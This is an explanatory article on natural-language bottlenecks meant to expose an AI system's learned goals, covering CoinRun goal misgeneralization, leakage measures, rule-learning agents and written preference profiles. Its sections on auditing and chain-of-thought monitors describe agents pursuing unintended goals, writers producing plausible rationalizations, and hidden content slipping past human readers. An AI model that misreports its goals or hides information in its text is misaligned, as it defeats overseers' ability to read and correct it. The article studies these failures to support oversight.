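# Natural-language bottlenecks between an AI system's preferences and its behavior

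## What is a natural-language bottleneck, and what is it meant to reveal?

A natural-language bottleneck is a stage in an AI system designed so that everything the system has learned about its goals passes through human-readable text before it affects behavior. One component, the writer, puts what the system has learned into ordinary sentences. Another, the reader, acts on those sentences and should have no other access to what the writer had. This is meant to let a person read the text, notice a goal that nobody intended, and change the wording before the system acts on it. Concept bottleneck models are an older, related design that uses a fixed vocabulary instead of free prose. They first predict a set of named human concepts and then compute an answer from them.

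Working versions of natural-language bottlenecks already exist. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) applied the term to agents that learn by trial and error. A language model describes what separated the agents' successful attempts from their failures, and the resulting rule guides the next round of learning. Berthon and van der Schaar built a bottleneck for education in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025). One component, the writer, takes a student's past answers and produces a short summary of what the student knows and gets wrong. Another, the reader, sees only that summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. The summary describes a student rather than a machine's goals, but the construction is the same, including the option of letting a teacher edit the summary before the reader uses it.

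The content a bottleneck for goals must carry is variously called goals, rewards, utilities or preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that alignment researchers usually assume a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent preferences. They object that these numbers leave out the reasons and evaluative concepts people use to choose. Text can at least express those. For an audit, it is enough to define preferences loosely as whatever a system has learned that steers it toward some outcomes over others.

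### The CoinRun agent

A natural-language bottleneck should expose goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent saw only the game's pixels. It started at the left of each level, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, which varied enough that it could not succeed by memorizing moves. In every level, the coin was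 at the far right, next to a wall.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end, which showed that its skills had transferred but its goal had not. The reward function did not cause this, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But going to the right-hand end had earned the same score throughout training and was apparently easier to learn.

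The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent's reward at test be low and that its path be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a "device", a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, comparing these probabilities gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, against about 0.07 for an agent that had lost its way. The definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents by the proxy goal, on levels where the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior, to check that a low score comes from pursuing the wrong goal and not from general incompetence.

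### What a text layer would add

Suppose someone rebuilt the CoinRun agent around a text layer. One part of the system, the writer, would produce a line describing the goal, and another part, the reader, would choose moves based on that line and the screen. Both "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit every rewarded training episode, so adding the text layer would not determine which goal the system learns. That depends on what Langosco and colleagues call inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others.

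The text could, however, show a person which goal the system learned. The usual way to find out is to test the system on a level with the coin somewhere else, but that works only if somebody has already thought of moving the coin. A person who reads "reach the right-hand end" only has to understand the task well enough to notice that the coin is missing from the sentence. Once somebody knows about the problem, a small change to training can greatly reduce it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much less likely to miss it at test.

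Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made an early case for language in this role. They proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent on it, so that people could inspect what the agent aims at separately from how it behaves. They suggested making natural language a central part of the agent's architecture because people already give feedback in it, because a system whose internal representations are language might generalize in ways that people can better predict, and because words might be easier to interpret than pictures of a network's internals when the concepts are abstract. They also sketched an agent in two parts, a plan generator that writes a human-readable plan and a plan executor that carries it out, with the user able to review the plan before it is executed. This is close to a writer and a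 reader, but inspecting a plan reveals less than inspecting a goal. On a CoinRun training level, for example, "run right, jump the gap, touch the coin" is a correct plan whether the agent's goal is to get the coin or to move right.

They warned that a reward model's internal representations will not by default correspond to short phrases, so developers will probably have to train them to do so, and must manage this "without producing rationalizations". A rationalization is a reason that sounds acceptable but did not produce the behavior. In the CoinRun case, if people reward the writer for goals that sound right, it will write "collect the coin" whatever the agent then does.

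### From preferences to behavior

Guarding against that takes a more exact statement of what the bottleneck promises. Let P stand for the learned preferences, T for the text, A for the action, and O for the current observation, which in CoinRun is the screen. The intended chain is

P → T → A, with O also feeding into A.

The reader has to see the screen, since no line of text could tell it when to jump, but the text must be its only source of information about P.

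Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when knowing the one gives no help in guessing the other. A bar adds what an observer already knows. The first condition on a bottleneck is then

I(A; P | T, O) = 0.

If the quantity is zero, knowing the learned preferences doesn't help predict the action once you have the text and the screen. A value above zero means there is a side path, a route by which preference information reaches behavior without passing through the text.

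The second condition replaces the text by its ordinary meaning, M, which is what a competent person would take from it:

I(A; P | M, O) = 0.

If the first condition holds and this one fails, the text has hidden content. The reader component is using word choice, punctuation or order to extract information about P that the plain sense of the words does not state. Leakage covers both routes. M is difficult to work with because it can't be measured directly, so someone has to decide which texts mean the same thing.

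Neither quantity makes sense unless P varies. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output falls to zero when the output never changes. The same is true of preferences, so the actions of a single trained agent, which has a single P, can't carry information about P. P can vary across users with different wishes or across repeated training runs. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found such variation across training runs. They trained more than 1,000 agents on simple mazes, in batches that differed only in the random seed, which determines the arbitrary starting numbers and the selection of levels. In one batch, all 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the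 gem, and most remained competent. Varying the seed will not always be enough. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization across several seeds, so an auditor of CoinRun agents would also need to vary how often the coin moves during training.

A small example shows what the two conditions detect. Suppose a CoinRun agent is equally likely to have learned to seek the coin or the right-hand end of the level. If it pursues its goal on a level where the coin is somewhere else, its destination reveals exactly one bit about P.

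| Arrangement | Bits that bypass the wording | Bits that bypass the meaning | The end-seeking agent, once its text is set to "collect the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text names the learned goal, and the reader acts on the text | 0 | 0 | Goes for the coin |
| Both texts read "collect the coin", and each agent acts on its learned goal directly | 1 | 1 | Runs to the end |
| The coin-seeker's text reads "collect the coin" and the end-seeker's "get the coin", and the reader treats the second phrase as an order to run right | 0 | 1 | Goes for the coin, though the meaning has not changed |
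| Each text names the learned goal, and each agent acts on its learned goal directly | 0 | 0 | Runs to the end |
| Each text names the learned goal, and the reader runs right whatever the text | 0 | 0 | Runs to the end |

The first condition misses the side path in the fourth row because it measures information rather than how the system is connected. That path carries only what the text already states, so the measure is zero. Only an intervention, in which someone changes the text by hand and checks whether behavior changes to match, can distinguish this arrangement from the genuine bottleneck in the first row. The choice of levels also matters, because when the coin is at the right-hand end, both agents go to the same place and every figure in the two middle columns is zero, however badly the bottleneck leaks.

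Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, develop a parallel framework for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Their framework starts from the opposite side, with how much the text tells an observer about the output, given the prompt. They prove that this quantity must be above zero for the reasoning to help a monitor, but that a value above zero doesn't guarantee that it will. The text may be informative about the wrong aspect of the output, as a CoinRun text could be if it predicted every jump but left out the destination. It may also be an after-the-fact explanation, which would still correlate with the output, so showing that a text predicts behavior doesn't answer the objection about rationalizations.

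### Where an audit can fail

The first weak point is the writer, which may misreport. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models can name the preference behind a demonstrated behavior. Gemini-3.1-Pro, then among the strongest available models that handle images, got about 63% right for preferences among options and 52% for preferences about sequences. Berthon and van der Schaar found that writing summaries was harder than reading them. Given a perfect summary of a simulated student, the reader GPT-4o predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy, but summaries made from raw answers often left out the student's characteristic errors. For one simulated student who forgot to carry in addition, the trained writer's summary, as printed in the paper, lists addition as a strength and contains nothing about carrying.

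A bottleneck in an agent also requires choosing which part the writer should describe. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how promising each situation was. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. A writer attached to the critic would have named the wrong goal, even if it described the critic accurately.

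How much harm a false text does depends on the rest of the system. If an agent's goal is to run to the right but its writer reports "collect the coin," a reader that relies only on the text will make the agent collect the coin, and the bad goal will have no effect. If the goal can also reach the reader by another path, the agent will still run to the right, and the same text will falsely reassure the person reading it. When P is a user's wishes, even a bottleneck with no other path does harm, because whatever the writer leaves out is lost.

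A description can also be true but too vague to be useful. "Finish the level," for example, fits both CoinRun goals. Sometimes the right words are hard to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of their agents' apparent color preferences to which of the image's three color channels each agent had come to rely on. "Go to the yellow line" therefore described all of the agents but predicted little about where they would go next. Even "reach the right-hand end" slightly simplifies the original agent's behavior, because that agent hit the displaced coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

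The reader may also interpret a sentence differently from a person, or have tendencies of its own. The last row of the table shows such a tendency in isolation. The text is accurate and nothing leaks, but the agent still runs to the right because the reader has the same habit in every run. Neither condition detects it. In grid-world experiments, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that an agent could contain relevant information and still act poorly, which is some reason to take this problem seriously. It also found that editing the agent's written reasoning strongly redirected which actions it favored, which is somewhat reassuring.

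Last, the person may miss the fault. Somebody who has watched a thousand training levels, each with the coin against the far wall, could read "reach the right-hand end" without seeing the problem. Anwar and colleagues make a similar distinction among a monitor's errors. An "information gap" arises when the monitor misjudges what the model will do given its text, and "elicitation error" when the monitor could foresee the output but still fails to recognize it as bad. Both errors add to their bound on how far a real monitor falls short of an ideal one. Using the model as its own monitor closes the information gap, but a human reader can't do this. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current language models, which they think have limited ability to hide messages in their reasoning, and they cite cases where misleading rationalizations fooled monitors.

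## How can an agent learn its behavior through a written rule?

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* introduces a method, PLLB, that trains agents on reward and a written rule at the same time. The agent attempts a task several times with its current policy, the procedure that picks its actions. A language model then compares the highest-reward attempts with the lowest-reward ones and writes a rule, which influences the agent's learning until a new rule replaces it.

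The poor attempts help the language model write better rules. Given only successes, it wrote rules for describing bird photographs that included irrelevant advice, such as to mention the bird's actions, and the descriptions earned less reward.

### The rule inside the update

In two of the five tasks, the agents use Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step the agent revises its estimate:

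Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_{t+1} + γ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), where a_{t+1} = argmax_a [ Q(s_{t+1}, a) + λ log π_L(a | s_{t+1}) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r_{t+1} is the reward that follows, and γ is a discount, slightly below 1, on later rewards. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest score. L is the written rule, and π_L(a | s) is the probability that a language model gives to action a when given the rule and the state s. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability shrinks, so the last term penalizes actions that conflict with the rule. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and with λ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning.

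The formula comes from *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), where a person supplied the instruction. The PLLB paper writes the rule's term with s_t, but Hu and Sadigh evaluate it at the next state, as above. This makes sense because the agent takes its next action there.

Suppose an agent in a maze steps east into a red cell, and the rule is to go south on red. The step itself earns nothing, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. With made-up numbers, the agent compares its options in the red cell like this:

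| Next action | Q in the red cell | Probability under the rule | Q plus log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.02 | 0.05 | −2.98 |
| South | 0.04 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| East | 0.06 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| West | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.99 |

Ordinary Q-learning would pick east and set the value of stepping into the red cell to 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. With the rule, the agent picks south and sets that value to 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. The penalty affects which action's value the agent passes back, but never becomes part of the value.

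After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q and no longer uses the rule. If the estimates stayed as they are in the table, it would leave the red cell by going east, against the rule. The rule can affect the final route only by changing the estimates during training. Hu and Sadigh also apply the penalty when the agent chooses which actions to try during training, so their agent would go south more often and learn the value of doing so.

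If a rule is irrelevant to a cell, the language model should give all four directions the same probability. The directions then carry the same penalty, and the agent learns as if there were no rule.

### Experiments with the number game

Hu and Sadigh designed a game in which a speaker can see which of five balls carry a reward and a listener can't. The speaker says a number, and the listener picks up a ball or quits. A ball loses its value once taken, and picking up a worthless ball costs a point. Any consistent matching of numbers to balls can earn full reward, but people prefer the obvious one, in which "3" means ball 3.

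Ordinary Q-learning solved the game as quickly as PLLB, but only PLLB's listener settled on the obvious code, reaching a similarity to it of 0.97 out of 1 after 6,000 episodes. The rules were poor at first. In the paper's example, the first rule was to pick ball 4 on hearing 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the language model did not arrive at picking the speaker's number until the fifth.

A language model might write down the obvious code regardless of what the agents are doing. To check, the researchers made the speaker use a scrambled code. The written rules matched the scrambled code (ball 4 for "2", ball 5 for "3"), and PLLB's listener adapted faster than one with a fixed instruction to pick the same number as its partner.

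The main control used corrupted rules, which the language model wrote after the researchers had swapped the labels on good and bad attempts or shuffled the rewards. After 1,000 episodes of the number game, average reward was 0.45 with corrupted rules and 0.80 with genuine ones. After 6,000 episodes, it was 0.80 and 0.96. Corrupted rules also did worse than genuine ones in the other tasks, so a rule's content matters, not just its presence. But in the number game, and in any single maze, agents learned no faster with genuine rules than with no rules. In those cases, the control shows that bad rules hurt but doesn't show that good rules help.

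### Colored mazes and paper bags

The mazes give better evidence that a rule can help. Each was a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the agent received more reward for reaching the goal in fewer steps. The researchers colored some cells as hints. They made a cell red half the time when the best move from it was south, and blue half the time when the best moves were north and then east. The PLLB agent's Q-values depended only on its position, so color could affect its learning only through the language model.

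All the final rules contained the red hint, and 60% contained the more complicated blue one. When the researchers moved the agents to a new maze with the same color code but a different route, PLLB learned it faster than ordinary Q-learning. An agent that could see the colors directly had a head start but took longer than PLLB to finish learning. PLLB also adapted to a maze where red meant west and blue meant east and then south. Its final rules contained the new red hint in every run and the new blue one in half.

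The rules also helped people. Fifty university students solved a maze in which they could see only the cells they had already visited. One group got no help, one got a picture of the best moves in a different maze with the same color code, and one got a PLLB rule learned in such a maze. The group with the rule needed the fewest steps. Students also rated the rule as more useful than the picture, most of whose moves did not carry over to the new maze. The experiment did not test whether the rule helped students predict what the agent would do or spot a flaw in what it had learned.

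In the last task, a robot arm had to lift a paper bag of unknown objects off a shelf. A fixed planner moved the arm, and the agent learned only where to grasp. A heavy bag can tear at the handles, the obvious place to grasp it. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, wrote the rule after comparing a successful grasp with a failed one. Its rules shifted toward gripping the middle of the bag instead of the handles. Over 20 random seeds, PLLB reached higher reward than either learning from images alone or following a rule that the same model wrote without seeing any outcomes. That rule favored the handles. PLLB also learned faster than both alternatives when the researchers changed the bag, its location and the surrounding clutter.

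### Strict bottlenecks and texts that only regularize

In a strict bottleneck, everything the agent has learned passes through the text. A text can instead act as a regularizer, pushing learning in some direction while the agent also learns directly from reward. Despite the name, the PLLB agents in the number game, the mazes and the bag task work in this second way. Reward changes their Q-values whether or not the rule is involved, and the agents use those Q-values to choose actions. Most of what they know affects their behavior this way, without passing through the text.

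To measure how much the text could do alone, the researchers removed the Q-values and had the language model choose every move from the final rules. It solved 0% of the mazes within the time limit. Some of that failure may be due to the model, Llama 2, which dates from 2023. A current model might well reach the goal, but only by exploring, because the rules don't contain the route. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* presents this as a strength, since an agent can use the method even when words can't fully describe what it has to do. It is a drawback for an overseer, who can't learn from the rules about any behavior that words can't describe.

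In the scrambled number game, text and reward disagreed. The listener with the fixed instruction to pick its partner's number learned the scrambled code slowly, but it did eventually learn it, and its behavior then no longer matched its text. Larger values of λ increased the delay. Someone who edited a PLLB rule to correct a bad goal should therefore expect the edit to slow the agent's learning but not change what it eventually learns, as long as reward still favors the old behavior. An edit made after training would not affect a Q-learning agent.

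The method comes closer to a strict bottleneck in its two picture tasks, where a language model describes an image and a second model, the listener, tries to reconstruct the image from the description. The rule goes into the describing model's prompt, and that model's weights never change. In one version, the listener also returns to its original weights at the start of every round, so lessons pass from one round to the next only through the rule. This version outperformed descriptions written without a rule. The improvement was larger when the listener kept its training between rounds, which let lessons accumulate in its weights as well as in the rule. A designer who resets the listener each round can therefore expect to lose some performance.

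### What an auditor of the rule would learn

An auditor who read the maze rules would learn what red means and, usually, what blue means. Reading the bag rules would show the auditor that the robot was moving away from the handles. These facts about the agents' training would be harder to see in a table of Q-values.

The rules are much less reliable as descriptions of the policy. One late maze rule is to go east on white cells until a red one appears, then south, then east again until a blue one. But the researchers left white about half the cells where south was best, so an agent that always went east on white would regularly go wrong. The trained agent must have learned to handle these cells better than the rule does, and that knowledge is in its Q-values. The late rule for the number game covers all five numbers but leaves out when to quit, although the game continues until the listener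 quits. Each update also averages over several rules, three in the game and four in the mazes, so an auditor who reads one rule sees only part of the text behind the update.

A more basic limit is that the language model writes the rule from recorded attempts and their rewards, without access to the Q-values. The rule is therefore a guess about what earned reward, which can differ from what the agent has learned to pursue. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* suggests that rules will make a misspecified reward easier to detect. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but the claim is plausible because a rule about what earns reward should show when the reward favors the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization is harder to detect this way because the reward can be correct and, as in CoinRun, the successful attempts can fit both the intended goal and the one the agent learned.

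The reasons given in the rules deserve even less trust. One of the bag rules is to grasp the middle of the surface "to ensure a stable grip." The model that wrote it was given images of grasps labeled with high or low reward, so it must have supplied the explanation itself. The paper acknowledges that rules could create false trust where safety is at stake, and suggests that people verify them.

Its "interpretability" score for the number game measures how closely the listener's behavior matches the code that people prefer, which doesn't address this problem. Agents with corrupted rules scored higher than agents with no rules, so an agent can score as more interpretable even when its text is wrong.

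### Other ways to learn through text

Some later systems leave more of the learning outside the text than PLLB does, and some leave less. Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, train an agent that is itself a language model. After each group of attempts, they use the records both to adjust the model's weights and to have a frozen language model add, revise, merge or re-score written rules. The highest-scoring rules go into the agent's prompt. This keeps the rules up to date as the agent changes, but Ye and Yu also intend the model to absorb stable behavior into its weights. Deleting a rule may then not remove the behavior, and an auditor who finds no rule for a behavior can't conclude that the agent hasn't learned it.

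*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) confines learning to the choice among written rules. In one example, the system decides when a city should issue one of its limited number of heat warnings. At each step, a frozen language model writes five candidate rules, such as warning above a certain heat index while at least three warnings remain. A small trained network selects one, and the language model acts on it. Everything the system learns from reward has to pass through that choice, which can convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per decision. This is close to a strict bottleneck for what the network learns, but the language model's existing tendencies can bypass it, because the model still sees the situation and its own earlier reasoning when it acts.

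That extra access may explain why the system's performance on heat warnings held steady when Tec and colleagues removed part of the network's usual training reward, a score from a language model that judges how informative the chosen rule is. The judge rated the rules chosen after this change as more generic and worse at predicting the best action, so success at the task evidently didn't depend on informative rules. The judge also rated every rule compatible with the action taken, which makes compatibility useless as a check. In a survey of 40 people, respondents preferred this system's explanations to those of an ordinary reasoning agent, but that doesn't establish that the explanations were true.

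Many current agents store everything new they learn as text. The model's weights stay fixed, and after each task it writes lessons that go into later prompts. What it learns can therefore affect its behavior only through the text, but the model can still ignore that text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested four such systems by damaging what the agents had stored. In one experiment with household tasks, replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols barely changed the success rate, which was 77.6%, compared with 78.4% with the real lessons. Replacing complete records of past attempts with irrelevant ones cut the rate to 47.8%.

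One of the four systems gives its agent lessons without full records, so the records can't have distracted the agent from the lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but scrambling them or replacing them with unrelated ones made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide behavior and that models rely more on their immediate context than on stored advice. These results are success rates, so the agent could have acted differently and succeeded just as often. Still, an auditor has little reason to assume from them that an agent is using a stored lesson.

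Other agents follow their lessons even when doing so hurts their performance. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents write collections of lessons, called playbooks, about tasks such as operating apps. One playbook lowered the agent's score by 69.6 percentage points compared with using no playbook. In another setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three playbooks produced by the same procedure from the same training tasks. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results probably has to do with how specific the lessons were and how much small mistakes hurt performance on the tasks.

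One harmful rule in these playbooks required the agent to always give a concrete, non-empty answer when it closed a task, but many of the tasks called for no answer. With such rules in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model that reviewed the lessons had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

A human auditor could easily have approved the rule too, since the fault is in how it fits the tasks, not in its wording. Pham and colleagues found such faults by experiment. They sorted each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons, included each block at random in half of the practice attempts, and compared success with and without it. Keeping only the blocks that helped, and choosing among several playbooks or none, raised average success to 66.9, compared with 55.5 for whole playbooks and 54.1 for no playbook.

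## How much of a person's preferences survives being written down?

Recommender systems offer a direct way to measure what a written description of preferences leaves out, although the preferences are people's rather than an AI system's. One model writes a profile of a person from their past choices, another predicts their next choice from the profile alone, and the prediction is compared with what the person actually chooses.

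### Training a profile writer

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, LangPTune, described in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*. The writer, a small language model, gets the descriptions of four films or books from a person's Amazon history, along with the person's reviews, and writes a profile of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reader, which receives the profile but doesn't receive the person's history, is an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It embeds the profile and every item in the catalog, then ranks the items by their similarity to the profile.

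Training alternates between the two. The reader learns to place each profile close to the item the person chose next. The writer produces two profiles of the same person, and training makes it more likely to write the one that led to the better ranking. In each round the new writer π maximizes

E[U(p)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here p is a profile, U(p) is the quality of the ranking it produces, and π_t is the writer from the previous round. The KL divergence measures how far the new writer's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and η sets how much movement is acceptable. The solution is

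π_{t+1}(p) ∝ π_t(p) · exp(η U(p))

If two profiles start out equally likely and ηU is 1 higher for one of them, that one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A second penalty lowers a profile's score if the original, untrained model would have been much less likely to write it. This keeps the prose close to the original model's, but the objective doesn't measure whether a profile is true or whether the reader interprets it as a person would.

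To see how much information the text leaves out, Gao and colleagues varied its maximum length. They scored rankings by NDCG@20, which here equals 1/log₂(r + 1) when the right film is in position r, and 0 when it is outside the top 20.

| What the recommender reads | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|
| Profile of up to 64 tokens | 0.0319 |
| Profile of up to 128 tokens | 0.0444 |
| Profile of up to 256 tokens | 0.0482 |
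| Profile of up to 512 tokens | 0.0494 |
| Descriptions of the four past items, with no profile step | 0.0543 |

All the scores are low because the recommender has to find one title among more than 10,000. With the longest profiles, it scores 91% as high as it does without a profile step, and with the shortest, 59%. Training the writer accounts for part of this performance. With an untrained writer and a trained reader, the score was 0.0456.

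These percentages cover only preferences that help predict the next choice. *POPI* (2025), which also trains a summary writer with a reward and a KL penalty, suggests that this training does little to make the writer keep anything that doesn't help with the task. Leaving the rest out is efficient for recommending films but awkward for auditing goals. In CoinRun, where both goals earned the same reward in training, a writer trained on reward alone would score no higher for stating which goal the agent had learned.

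Profiles can lose much more than LangPTune's did. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize users' whole histories, then checked the profiles for the preferences that a benchmark's questions depend on. Only 34.0% were recoverable. Shortening each profile for a particular task reduced this to 30.2%. The full profiles supported 97.5% of the claims in the shortened ones, so checking those claims would have found few errors despite the further loss.

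### Giving the text to a different reader

LangPTune trains the model that writes a profile together with the model that reads it, so a good score could mean that the profile describes the person well or that the two models have developed a private code. Gao and colleagues tested for such a code by giving the profiles to people and to GPT-4, neither of which had taken part in the training. Each reader saw a profile and two films, and guessed which film the user had watched next.

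| Text | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile from the trained writer | 58.89% | 76.67% |
| Profile from the untrained writer | 54.67% | 73.33% |
| Descriptions of the past items | 57.11% | 75.56% |

Guessing would give 50%. People scored 4 points higher with trained profiles than with untrained ones, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.201), so the study doesn't establish that training made the profiles more informative to humans. The results do count against the profiles having turned entirely into a code, since that should have made both outside readers less accurate.

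The test is less able to detect hidden content added to otherwise readable prose, because that content wouldn't lower the outside readers' scores. GPT-4's lead of about 18 points over people probably comes from its knowledge of films or from people's limited attention rather than from hidden content, since the lead is just as large for the plain item descriptions, where the writer had no chance to hide anything. A better test would give the recommender the same pairs of films and check whether training the writer improved the recommender's guesses more than people's.

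Written preference summaries are easier to test on other models than on people. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that their summaries transfer well across tasks and model families. This suggests that the useful content is in the ordinary meaning of the words, though language models trained on similar text could all read the summaries in a way that people don't.

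A different reader can also do badly for reasons unrelated to codes, because how much a profile conveys depends partly on which model reads it. When Liu, Wu and colleagues shortened profiles for questions about professional emails, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader but fell slightly with Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini.

### Naming the dimensions of a choice

In a page of free prose it is hard to tell which sentence produced a prediction. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead describe a person by a short list of named dimensions. They start from a standard model of choice:

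P(a chosen over b) = σ(θ · [φ(a) − φ(b)])

Here φ(a) is the embedding of option a, a list of 4,096 numbers; θ holds the person's weight on each number; and σ converts the result to a probability. Two films differ in thousands of ways, so a few choices aren't enough to tell which differences mattered, and people can't interpret the individual weights.

The method finds the dimensions in five steps:

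1. It samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. A model condenses the reasons into a few dimensions, such as "emotional depth" or "action intensity" for films, and describes the low and high end of each.
4. A model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and these judgments give every option a score.
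5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding along which each score rises.

With ten dimensions, a person's preferences become ten weights, which the system can express in words from "prefer to skip" to "love".

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Some people only made the choices, while others also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice and could keep each inference, remove it, or move it along a five-step scale. The table shows how much the model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, on choices it had not seen.

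| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding people's decisions to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding people's re-ratings of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The edits helped most when the model had seen few choices. The comparison with random directions in the first row shows that the named dimensions were well chosen, but it can't show how much they leave out. They cover only about 15% of the variation in how the options' embeddings differ. But the ten directions that cover the most variation cover about twice as much and predicted people's choices no better, so much of what distinguishes two options evidently has little to do with which one people pick.

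In every group, people preferred the summaries that included their edits, even the film group, whose edits did not improve accuracy. The preference and accuracy results aren't exactly comparable, because the edits carried more weight in the summaries people saw than in the later accuracy analysis. Even so, a person's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will do.

### Describing what raters reward

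Developers train language models on large datasets of people's choices between two responses, usually without knowing in detail what those choices reward. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes such datasets using a few concepts. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. This network rebuilds the difference from a small number of features, whereas a text autoencoder rebuilds its input from prose. Each dataset gets 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model looks at examples of each feature and names it, and a second model checks the name on new pairs. A regression then estimates how each feature affects the chance that people prefer a response, controlling for length.

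Across seven datasets, these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A reward model, a full language model trained to predict the same choices, reached 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features recover 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement the embeddings allow. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that just 5–10 concepts per dataset accounted for much of the signal in the embeddings.

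But the predictions use the features' numerical values, not their names. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to, so the names alone probably recover less than two-thirds. The names are somewhat related to the reasons people give. In one dataset where annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

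One description revealed that people on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, tended to vote against responses that refused a request, even when the alternative was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss elsewhere.

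In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that annotators rejected sustainability advice because it had nothing to do with the question. A reader who saw only the description could easily conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them identified as center or left-leaning. A model trained on the same data could also learn to penalize environmental advice where it is relevant.

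### Does editing a profile change the recommendations?

The evidence so far is mostly about prediction, but a profile can predict well and still be a poor way to control recommendations. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested control by adding a sentence to film profiles asking for more or less of something and measuring what changed. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". A recommender then ranked 100 films, half of which matched the request. The measure was again AUC, here the probability that a matching film ranks above a non-matching one.

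When a language model scored the films, edits asking for more of a topic raised the AUC by 0.048 on average, and edits asking for less lowered it by 0.027. The average change was in the intended direction for 89 of the 94 topics when the edit asked for more and for 76 when it asked for less. So edits usually work, but their effects are small. Edits about genres changed the AUC more than three times as much as edits about content warnings. Asking not to see films where the dog dies changed it by only 0.001.

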